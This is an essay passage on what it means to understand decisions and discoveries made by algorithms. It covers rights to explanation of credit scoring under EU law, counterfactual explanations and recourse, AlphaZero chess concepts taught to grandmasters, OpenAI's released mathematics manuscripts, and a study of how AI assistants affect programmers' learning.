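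If a lender refuses a customer credit before then, she may therefore have a right to an explanation of decisions by high-risk systems even though the rules for classifying a system as high-risk do not yet apply. The lender could argue that it has nothing to explain. She could reply that the list in Annex III already exists, and that the legislators postponed many provisions but not the right to an explanation. It is hard to say who would win.

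If a high-risk system is already in use before the Act's high-risk rules start, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to the text of the amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But a private lender that installs a credit model in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design might never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86.

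The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions, and clarifying that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Member states seem to have resisted. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 from an early compromise text. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a revised draft from the Cypriot presidency restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions.

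The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The changes that the law firm Lewis Silkin describes in *Digital Rulebook* (2026) do not alter Article 22, but they affect access requests, which CK used to get her explanation. A company could treat requests as excessive if it showed that the requester had an abusive intention, for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause the company harm. That would not have stopped CK, who kept asking because she had not had an answer. None of this is law yet, and talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members have agreed their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

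### Counterfactual explanations

The kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested has been popular in computer science since Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. In one of their examples, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have offered her a loan if she had earned £45,000, without explaining how its model works. Wachter and colleagues hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to succeed next time.

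A computer can search for a counterfactual. Let x be the facts about the applicant, and let f(x) be the model's decision. The program looks for other facts, x′, that are as close as possible to x but lead to a different decision:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d is a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a single calculation, in which f gives a numerical score and y′ is the score the applicant wants:

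minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the score of x′ is far from the target y′, and the second is large when x′ is very different from the applicant. The program raises λ, which gives the first term more weight, until the score of x′ is acceptably close to y′.

Suppose a lender scores each application as 2 × income − 3 × missed payments, with income in thousands of euros a month, and approves those that score at least 3. Marta earns 2,000 euros a month and has missed one payment, so she scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the lender refuses her.

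| | Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta as she is | 2 | 1 | 1 | Refuse |
| With more income | 3 | 1 | 3 | Approve |
| Without the missed payment | 2 | 0 | 4 | Approve |
| With more income and another missed payment | 3 | 2 | 0 | Refuse |

The second and third rows are both counterfactual explanations. Each changes one fact by one unit, but that doesn't make them equally close to Marta's situation, because a thousand euros a month and a missed payment are not comparable units. Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by how much that fact typically varies between people, measured as the median distance of people's values from the median value. If that figure is 1 for income and 0.5 for missed payments, the extra income is at a distance of 1 and the clean record at a distance of 2, so the program recommends earning more.

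This scale fails in an ordinary case, when more than half of all applicants have never missed a payment, because the typical variation in missed payments is then zero and the program cannot divide by it. Somebody then has to choose another scale, and that choice affects which explanation Marta receives, although either explanation would be true. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a real model may have hundreds of counterfactuals and somebody still has to choose a few.

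A counterfactual is easy to understand partly because it contains so little information. If the lender tells Marta only that an income of 3 would have been enough, she knows about that one case. She can't work out, as she could with the formula, that another missed payment would cancel the benefit of a rise in income, as the last row shows. She has what Zhou and Danks call difference-making intelligibility, but to plan for a future in which several things may change, she needs something closer to the rule.

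In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Mark Keane and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods of generating counterfactuals and found that only 21% had been tested with users. A lender can therefore be quite sure that a counterfactual is true of its model, but not that it will help the customer.

### What Marta can change

Marta cannot go back and make the payment on time. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, distinguish explaining a decision from giving a person recourse, meaning a change she can make that would reverse it. Their method searches among actions and not among all possible facts:

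minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a set of changes to the facts about Marta, and A(x) is the set of actions open to someone in her position. The designer can specify that people cannot choose to change their age, that they can gain a degree but not lose one, and that their number of past missed payments cannot go down. The easiest action left for Marta is to earn another thousand euros a month.

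When a model adds up weighted facts, as this one does, the method either finds an action that would change the result or proves that none exists. Karim has the same income as Marta but has missed three payments, so he scores 4 − 9 = −5 and would need an income of 6, three times what he earns. If the designer assumes that nobody can raise their income by more than half, Karim has no recourse. Marta does, because she needs to raise hers by exactly half, from 2 to 3. Ustun and colleagues propose that, before using a model, lenders check how many of the people it would refuse have no way to change the result. This check is useful because Karim's explanation could be perfectly clear and still leave him nothing to do. However, its result depends heavily on the designer's assumptions, which were made here without asking Karim about his chances of promotion.

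Waiting can also be a form of recourse. If the lender counts only payments missed in the last three years, Marta may not need to do anything else. A list limited to actions like earning more money would leave out waiting, the easiest option.

The lender should still mention the missed payment, even though Marta can't undo it. She may have paid on time, in which case the record is wrong and the explanation shows her what to correct. The Court of Justice links the right of access to correction, since people need to see their data to have errors fixed. Unchangeable facts matter even more when a decision may be discriminatory. The Vienna expert gave CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have gone into her score. If her sex had lowered it, she would have had no recourse in Ustun and colleagues' sense, but she would have had good reason to complain. An explanation that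 covers only what the applicant can change would be more useful for planning but less useful for contesting the decision.

Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, correct a different mistake. Searching for the nearest x′, or simply adding a to x, assumes that a person can change one fact while the others stay as they are. In life, changing one thing often changes others. Karimi and colleagues replace x + a with the facts that would result from the action and its effects:

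minimise cost(a), subject to f(xₐ) = approve

xₐ describes the person as they would be after the action took effect. The program needs a causal model to calculate xₐ. The model specifies how each fact about the person depends on the others.

In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the applicant's bank balance comes to at least $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which makes $200,000. According to an ordinary counterfactual explanation, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if 30% of any increase in salary ends up in her bank account, a raise to $85,000 also increases her balance to $28,000, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is exactly $225,000. She then needs a raise of only $10,000, rather than the $25,000 given in the ordinary explanation.

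Side effects can also make the advice fail. Marta might earn another thousand euros by working nights, become too tired to keep track of her bills, and miss another payment. Her score would then be 0, lower than when she started, even though she followed the advice.

The correction by Karimi and colleagues is sound, but lenders will find it hard to apply. In related work from 2020, Karimi, Julius von Kügelgen and others showed that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations, and they developed methods that aim for a high probability of success instead. A lender knows a good deal about Marta's finances but very little about how night shifts affect her, which she probably knows better than any model. This is a reason to recommend an action and also tell her how income and missed payments combine, so that she can apply the rule to her own life. Explaining the rule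 also avoids making the lender collect more information about her private life to give better advice.

A correct recommendation can become outdated. If the lender raises the threshold from 3 to 4 while Marta is looking for better-paid work, an income of 3 will no longer be enough, even if she understood the old rule and acted on it successfully. The lender could prevent this by promising to approve her if she reaches the stated income within a year. This promise would not add to her comprehension, but it would make the explanation much more useful to her.

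### Speaking up for oneself

Recourse concerns how Marta can meet the lender's rule. She may also want to say that the lender has applied the rule wrongly, or that the rule is unfair. Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a moral right to explanations on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. Her argument, somewhat simplified, goes like this:

1. People have an important interest in being able to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within institutions.
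2. In hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid, those who don't know the rules can neither plan to meet them nor hold decision-makers responsible for mistakes and unfairness.
3. To do these things, people need causal explanations, which show how the rules led to a decision, and normative explanations, which show what is supposed to justify the rules.
4. Institutions can usually provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.
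5. So people have a right to them.

The second step may not exclude a phone contract, even though CK could have tried another operator. A credit agency can be harder to avoid than the companies it advises. CK never chose to deal with Dun & Bradstreet, and another operator might have bought the same score.

Vredenburgh's normative explanations require more of companies than the Court of Justice does. Under the judgment, CK can find out which of her data the company used and by what procedure. If she learned that her address had lowered her score, she could still wonder why people in her street should get lower scores because of their neighbours' debts. The company might have a good reason or a bad one, but describing the calculation would not reveal it. Similarly, Marta may see at once that she loses 3 points for a missed payment and have no idea why the lender thinks 3 is reasonable. Without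 the lender's reason, she can check the arithmetic but has trouble judging whether the rule is justified.

The fourth step is plausible for simple scoring rules and less certain elsewhere. Companies worry that people will manipulate a model once they know how it works. Marta would do nothing wrong by earning more to get a loan, but she would by inventing an employer. Checking employers, which lenders do anyway, is a better remedy for that than keeping the model secret. Judging by the pneumonia models, an intelligible model need not be much less accurate either.

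The third step seems too strong if it means that each person must understand the explanation herself. People often advocate for themselves through somebody who knows more, such as a lawyer, a consumer group or a trade union. A patient can complain about an operation without understanding the surgery if another surgeon examines the records for her. Vredenburgh could reply that CK would still need some understanding of her own to tell her lawyer what she wanted and to decide whether a settlement was acceptable. That is true, but she would need much less understanding than her lawyer.

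### Explanation without power

An explanation may also take the place of something more useful. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warn against a "transparency fallacy", the belief that giving individuals information lets them protect themselves. Most people do not have the time, money or expertise to use that information. A company can send Marta a clear letter, satisfy the regulator, and keep refusing people for bad reasons. If she learns from the letter only how to improve her own figures, she may be encouraged to treat an unfair rule as a personal shortcoming, much as Kate Harps did with her boss's complaints about her typing.

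CK's history strongly supports this objection. She had an order from the data protection authority and a final judgment from a federal court, and Dun & Bradstreet still told her nothing more. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after that judgment, and the court in Vienna still had to apply the ruling to her case. Over those years, the disputed contract would have cost her less than €650. Few people would have persisted over such a sum, and a better-written explanation would not have changed the reasons most of the others had for giving up.

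The rights in Article 22 are not very strong either. CK may contest the decision and have a person review it, but the article neither requires the reviewer to give reasons nor specifies what would oblige the reviewer to change the result. A reviewer who sees the same score and trusts it will probably refuse her again. For contesting to make a difference, the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the score, access to other evidence, and enough time to consider it. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, addresses part of this.

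Defenders of explanation can argue that a right to contest a decision is hard to use without an explanation of it. If Marta can appeal but doesn't know that the missed payment counted against her, she may send the reviewer three years of payslips when one bank statement would have settled the matter. This was the Court of Justice's reason for connecting Article 15 with Article 22. It is a good reason for wanting both rights, but it doesn't justify a company offering an explanation instead of the right to contest.

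CK contested her refusal for years without understanding how the company had scored her. She acted intentionally and could say why. She knew who had refused her, whose assessment the operator had used, and that the company's account of her excellent credit did not fit the result. Her comprehension was mostly of the dispute and hardly at all of the model. How far she could act on it depended on an authority willing to issue an order, courts willing to hear her, and a lawyer.

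Some remedies require even less understanding from the person affected. A data protection authority can demand information from a company and examine how its system treats thousands of customers, which might reveal a bias that an explanation given to one customer would not show. The GDPR also allows non-profit organisations to complain on people's behalf. If an authority found that Dun & Bradstreet's model lowered the scores of everybody on CK's street without good reason, and ordered the company to stop, her neighbours could get phone contracts without learning that they had a score.

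## Machine discoveries in chess and mathematics

Computers have played chess better than people for decades, but players may not consult one during a tournament game. A player therefore benefits from what computers have discovered only if she has learned to find the right moves herself. By contrast, a regulator can make a credit agency change its model without the agency's customers learning anything about it.

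In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to pass some of this knowledge on. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers, most of whom work at DeepMind, wanted to know whether it had learned anything the best human players did not know, and whether those players could learn it.

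### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations and choose the best one. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. This is a strong assumption, though it has worked for many concepts in other networks. To find a direction, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with one that it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in the rejected one, the concept v is the solution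 to

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The condition requires the concept to be at least as strongly present in the preferred continuation as in the rejected one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small makes most of them zero, so the concept contains little that is irrelevant. A v of all zeros also meets the condition as written, so a working version has to require some minimum difference. For plans that aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, hoping to find what the program had learned late in its training. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, a large gap at AlphaZero's level.

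This produced many candidate concepts, and the researchers used two filters to choose among them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on the concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

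To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's positions than from those on the human positions. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Humans may already know a concept that passes the novelty test, because the test compares games, and players may know ideas that seldom appear in their games. Schut and colleagues accept that the concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage. They suggest that the new part may be how AlphaZero applies them in particular kinds of position.

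### Teaching four grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four players who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles came before the study period and which came after. They never named or described the concepts to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

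| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last two changes as 16 and 6 points. The 6 would be right for 7 out of 16.)

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these gains and losses give a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement would probably still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

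A more serious problem is that no other grandmasters took the two tests without studying the concepts in between. The researchers did make this comparison for their student networks, so they know the networks learned something specific. The human players may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players this experienced look for surprising moves anyway. They do, but a player who has just got all 12 puzzles wrong has a strong reason to look harder. A control group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would help settle this. Each test had four puzzles per concept, so some of the puzzles in the second test may also have been easier by chance. The researchers call their result a proof of concept, which seems right.

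The scores could also understate what the players learned. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues attribute this to overthinking or the pull of familiar strategies, but choosing a different move might sometimes be good practical judgement. AlphaZero never gets tired and can calculate complicated positions. A human who sees the same plan may reasonably prefer one she is less likely to misplay.

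### What the grandmasters could explain

The players' comments give some evidence of comprehension. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would move the bishop further up the board, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour weakens Black's king, though it looks like a waste of time. After seeing the continuation, the player called it clever because "it provokes h6 after which f5 is not great", meaning that the pawn's advance spoils one of Black's plans. The player added that White could later attack the advanced pawn.

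So the player could say why the move was good, and someone who understood the reason could play it intentionally, to weaken the king. A player who could answer only "because AlphaZero would play it" would be more like Eleanor, who refuses a steak on her friend's word. However, the researchers thought that the novel part of AlphaZero's idea came later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. After this sacrifice, White is better if the pawn is on its new square but lost if it is still on its original one. The player's published comment doesn't mention the sacrifice and explains the move in terms that any strong player would already know.

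This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying it and two of the four afterwards. That is some improvement in enabledness, but two puzzles are very little evidence.

Another grandmaster had the reverse experience. Schut and colleagues describe a concept of gaining space on the board while behind in material. Before any teaching, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move in a puzzle, and after seeing the rest of the line explained it well, saying that White was in no hurry and Black had no way to hit back. In the final test, AlphaZero again chose space over winning back material, advancing a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black had a reply that seemed to keep the extra material. Like the expert on hand spinning who cannot spin, the grandmaster could state the general idea but did not apply it.

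Nobody can state exactly what the concepts are, including the people who found them. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. They drew graphs linking each discovered concept to human ones such as space and recapture, but these links are a starting point for interpretation rather than a definition. If comprehension takes a form that a person can state, the grandmasters comprehended particular plans but acquired at most enabledness with respect to the concepts themselves.

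### The manuscripts OpenAI released

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that the company had put about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 of the resulting manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. On average, a result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Unlike Schut and colleagues, who had selected a few teachable ideas and given people time to study them, OpenAI released the manuscripts all at once and left mathematicians to work out what was in them.

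Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check whether each step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof in October. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after somebody found a sign error, and revised 14 more. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs.

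### Using a proof without grasping it

A very small theorem shows what a checked proof does for its user. The first n odd numbers add up to n²:

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

The usual proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² starts with n = 1, where it is clearly true. If it is true for some n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². So it is also true for the next n, and the one after that. A computer can easily check this proof. Someone who has never read it can then use the theorem to work out that the odd numbers from 1 to 99 add up to 2,500, and be certain of the answer.

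Another person pictures a single square tile. Adding three tiles in an L-shaped border makes a two-by-two square, adding five more makes a three-by-three square, and so on. She can see why the theorem is true, and she may wonder whether cubes can be built the same way. They can, since wrapping layers of 7, 19 and 37 blocks around a single corner block makes a cube of 64 blocks, with sides of four. The first person relies on the same theorem but has no particular reason to ask this question.

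One of the results OpenAI released shows how much a person might do with a theorem without understanding its proof. The Riemann hypothesis says that no zero of the zeta function has a real part greater than ½. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The claimed result is that, for some number c below 1, no zero has a real part greater than c. If this is correct, the standard estimate of the number of primes below a large number x is off by at most roughly xᶜ. Number theorists who accept the result can use it in their own proofs straight away, without understanding how the model ruled out the zeros.

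A checked proof therefore enables a mathematician to do a good deal even if she comprehends very little of the argument. She can cite the theorem, apply it, and stop looking for a counterexample. She can even experiment with the Lean file. If she deletes an assumption and the check fails at some step, she learns that the step depends on that assumption.

She still has to make sure that the theorem in the file is the one she wants. The computer only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, so if somebody has translated the problem wrongly, it will verify a proof of something else. The check also doesn't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science notes. It doesn't show why the theorem is true, whether the method would work on a related problem, or what to ask next. The file contains every step, so she has all the relevant truths, but like Lewis Carroll's pupil,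 she accepts each premise without seeing how they lead to the conclusion. Programmers can end up in a similar position with working software that nobody on their team understands.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which mathematicians issued in June 2026, makes a related claim about the whole discipline. It states that mathematics produces understanding, clarity and judgement as well as results, and that people need this expert knowledge to use mathematics effectively and to find significant new questions. The example of the odd numbers supports the claim about finding questions, but the claim about effective use seems too strong, because people routinely apply theorems they couldn't prove.

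### How mathematicians responded

The Association for Human Mathematics, an American organisation with a reported 752 members, condemned the release two days later. The Indian Express article *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject, called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It wanted a return to "a vision of science that centres human understanding". Its members had already pledged not to work with commercial AI companies, so it was unlikely to welcome the release.

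Part of the complaint was about who decides what mathematicians work on. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group that it had helped set up at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, because this might leave everyone else behind. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, but it had not followed this part. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group had also asked companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing, and OpenAI did publish estimates of the computing and the number of problems it had tried.

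Peter Woit of Columbia University gave a reason for the complaint about understanding in his blog post *Slopocalypse*. He argued that mathematicians earn credit by solving open problems, but that solutions are only a proxy for new understanding, which is what matters. The proxy works well as long as people have to understand a problem to solve it, since they can then teach their methods to others. Once a model can solve problems in bulk, a solution no longer shows that someone understood the problem. Woit also thought the collection was badly organised, reported that some of the proofs were wrong, and asked whether anyone could trust the Lean checks.

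Other mathematicians were more impressed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the result about the zeta function would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. He was not replying to the association, and his view is compatible with its judgment about whether publishing the theorem in this way helps mathematics, since he was judging only how remarkable the theorem is. More than two dozen Fields medalists had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

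Terence Tao comes closer to disagreeing with the association. Willison (2026) quotes a magazine profile from June in which Tao looks forward to "big mathematics", large collaborations where people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. This would be good for human understanding if people followed the overall argument and left the details to AI. But in October OpenAI's model received whole problems and returned whole proofs, so nobody had followed even the overall argument.

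The association is right that proofs are not yet human understanding, but it goes too far in denying that the release advances mathematics at all. If the result about the zeta function holds up, number theorists can prove things they could not prove before, and they will understand some of those proofs.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

Henk de Regt offers a test that helps separate what is intelligible in these examples from what isn't. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he argues that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. One of his examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who has grasped it can see that heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. She needs equations only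 to find out by how much. De Regt treats passing this test as sufficient for a theory to be intelligible to someone, but not necessary.

By this test, a theorem can be intelligible when its proof is not. A number theorist who reads that the zeta function has no zeros beyond c can see at once that the primes must be more evenly spread than anyone had shown. But she may not understand the proof well enough to guess where it would fail for a similar function. Understanding the result can mean understanding the statement or the proof, and each depends on what the mathematician wants to do. The statement may already be intelligible to her for proving things about primes, even though the proof is not yet intelligible to her for attacking the full Riemann hypothesis.

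The grandmaster who saw that the pawn's advance would spoil Black's plan also passes, at least for that position. But qualitative judgement has limits in chess. The queen sacrifice is good or disastrous depending on whether one pawn has moved one square, so a player who feels that such sacrifices are promising still has to calculate before she can act on AlphaZero's idea.

People can also wrongly believe that they have seen the consequences. Zhu and colleagues cite a warning by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) about illusions of understanding in science that relies on AI. A fluent manuscript could easily produce one of these, the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists think they are investigating every hypothesis but are investigating only those that suit their AI tools. The 4,000 problems carry this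 risk because someone had already stated each of them precisely enough to put to a model. Mathematicians who concentrated on the answers might neglect questions that nobody could yet formulate.

### Understanding as a skill

De Regt's test suits someone who can reason about a theory. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025) focuses more on people who are good at doing something. Stuart distinguishes pragmatic understanding from explanatory understanding, which is roughly grasping a correct explanation, and from objectual understanding, which is grasping how the parts of a subject fit together. He defines pragmatic understanding in terms of a thing's "affordance space", the set of actions it makes possible. A person has pragmatic understanding of something when she has skills that help her use it to achieve some aim, and is responsible for having those skills.

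Stuart thinks understanding requires skills, not just abilities. Good eyesight is an ability, but better eyesight doesn't by itself give people more understanding. A radiologist who can spot a tumour in an X-ray has a skill, because she learned it through practice, it applies to a particular task, and she has some control over how she uses it. Stuart thinks she understands X-rays to some extent even if she can't describe her method. He disagrees with John Bengson, who holds that practical understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method and that skilful action is only its typical result. Stuart replies that people often master a method before anyone has spelled it out, and cites a four-year study in which ecologists did so.

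On this account, the grandmasters can understand AlphaZero's concepts without a description of them. They have pragmatic understanding if they can now find the right kind of move in new positions, and can do so because they worked at it. Stuart adds that a skill is more developed the better it survives changes in circumstances, so the new puzzles were the right sort of test, but there were too few of them. Without a control group, it is also unclear whether the players learned only to distrust obvious moves, which would be a skill at solving this kind of puzzle but not an understanding of any particular concept.

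Looking up a checked theorem and citing it takes hardly any skill. Stuart says that scientists who look up a new term online and use it without difficulty have at best a "deviant" kind of pragmatic understanding, because they have achieved very little. A number theorist who spends a year learning which problems the new theorem can solve, and how to rearrange a problem so that it applies, has achieved much more. Stuart would presumably say that she understands how to use the theorem, even if she still can't follow its proof. He argues that no current or near-future algorithm, including the model that wrote the proof, can have such understanding, but that people can build their own skills by using one as a tool or collaborator.

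Stuart's pragmatic understanding is close to enabledness, except that it has to be praiseworthy. Whether someone understands therefore depends partly on who is judging. Stuart accepts that being able to read can count as an achievement for a beginner but not for a working scientist. This may be a sensible way to assign credit, but it matters less for agency, because a player who picked up AlphaZero's ideas without effort could act on them just as well as one who had struggled.

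### Reasons to understand what a machine has settled

Zhu and colleagues list four purposes that understanding serves, only one of which is spotting mistakes. All four also apply to the mathematicians' dispute, so people may have reason to understand a proof even if a computer can find and check it.

| Purpose | Example from Zhu and colleagues | A case in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective agency: working out what to pursue | Someone compares careers and reconsiders her goals | A researcher decides which problems still deserve years of her life |
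| Effective action: achieving a goal and correcting faults | An engineer finds out why an AI-generated program fails | A reader finds a sign error and repairs the proof |
| Collective governance: deciding together and holding people to account | Community representatives learn who gains from a public investment and who bears the risks | Mathematicians debate who should choose problems for AI models |
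| Epistemic value: understanding for its own sake | Someone studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity | The same |

A reliable checker reduces the need to understand a proof in order to correct it, but the other reasons for understanding mostly remain. The researcher in the first row can't leave her choice to Lean, because it depends on what she finds interesting, which Lean doesn't check. Different purposes also require understanding different things. She may need only an outline of the new proofs, while the mathematicians in the third row may need to know more about OpenAI than about the zeta function.

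Zhu and colleagues propose ways to design AI systems for these purposes. In one, people learn alongside the main work without delaying it, for instance by reconstructing a result or trying other solutions after the AI has finished. The researchers work through two hypothetical cases, an energy technology discovered by AI and a decision about public investment. They say that these cases illustrate the approach but do not show that it is effective.

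These cases also show the difference between a gap in the evidence and a gap in someone's understanding of it. The manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had gaps in the evidence, and better teaching would not have made their proofs correct. If nobody can follow a Lean proof, what's missing is understanding, and checking the proof again won't supply it. The workshops and conferences that OpenAI has promised to fund on understanding the major results could help. Attendance and participants' opinions of how much they had learned would be weak evidence that they did. A better test, similar to the one the grandmasters took, would give participants a related problem that the model has not solved for them and compare their attempts with those of mathematicians who had only been told that the theorem was true.

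## Programmers who work with AI assistants

A mathematician who cites a theorem from a Lean file did not write the proof and may not be able to follow it. Many programmers are now in a similar position with code they submit under their own names. An assistant writes the code, the program runs, and the programmer goes on to the next task, perhaps without learning anything that would help her if the program stopped working. Researchers can test this by giving an assistant to some programmers and not to others.

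### Learning a library with and without help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran an experiment with 52 developers. All of them wrote Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a Python program do several things at once, such as counting seconds while it waits for a file. The researchers randomly gave half the developers a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o, could see their code, and would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone could search the web and had the same short introduction to the ideas they would need.

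The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run, then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Afterwards, they took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code that uses Trio, and finding errors in code. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the developers knew a quiz was coming, although the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

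Developers with the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those without it. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. This is a large difference for an hour's work, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Developers without the assistant did better at every level of experience. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished.

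Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that people are treating Shen and Tamkin's paper as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber". The paper doesn't show that AI makes programmers slower. In a pilot with 20 developers, those with the assistant finished significantly faster, and recordings showed that the others struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin therefore added syntax hints to the main experiment. That was sensible if they wanted to study how people learn Trio, but it removed one of the difficulties that assistants help with most.

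### What debugging tests

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions. Shen and Tamkin show this in a graph without giving the figures, and they had not planned the comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result. The debugging gap matters because debugging is a good test of whether comprehension enables someone to act.

Suppose a developer using Trio wants her timer to pause for a second between numbers. She needs to write "await" before the instruction to sleep. If she leaves it out, Python prepares the pause but never carries it out, and the timer prints all its numbers at once. Even if she can say what "await" means and explain a correct timer line by line, to repair the faulty one she has to infer from the output that the pause isn't happening, and then see that a missing word would explain it. As with the "1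 bottles" error in the counting song, she can work out what to change once she knows why the program misbehaves.

A developer who had only memorised facts about Trio, as Ryle's chess player memorised his maxims, could answer some of the conceptual questions but would struggle with a fault she had never seen. She also needs to be able to debug when the assistant makes a mistake. The quiz is an imperfect test of this skill because it asked people to diagnose faults on paper, not to build or repair a program. Nobody in the experiment took the quiz with an assistant either, though a developer could ask one for help at work.

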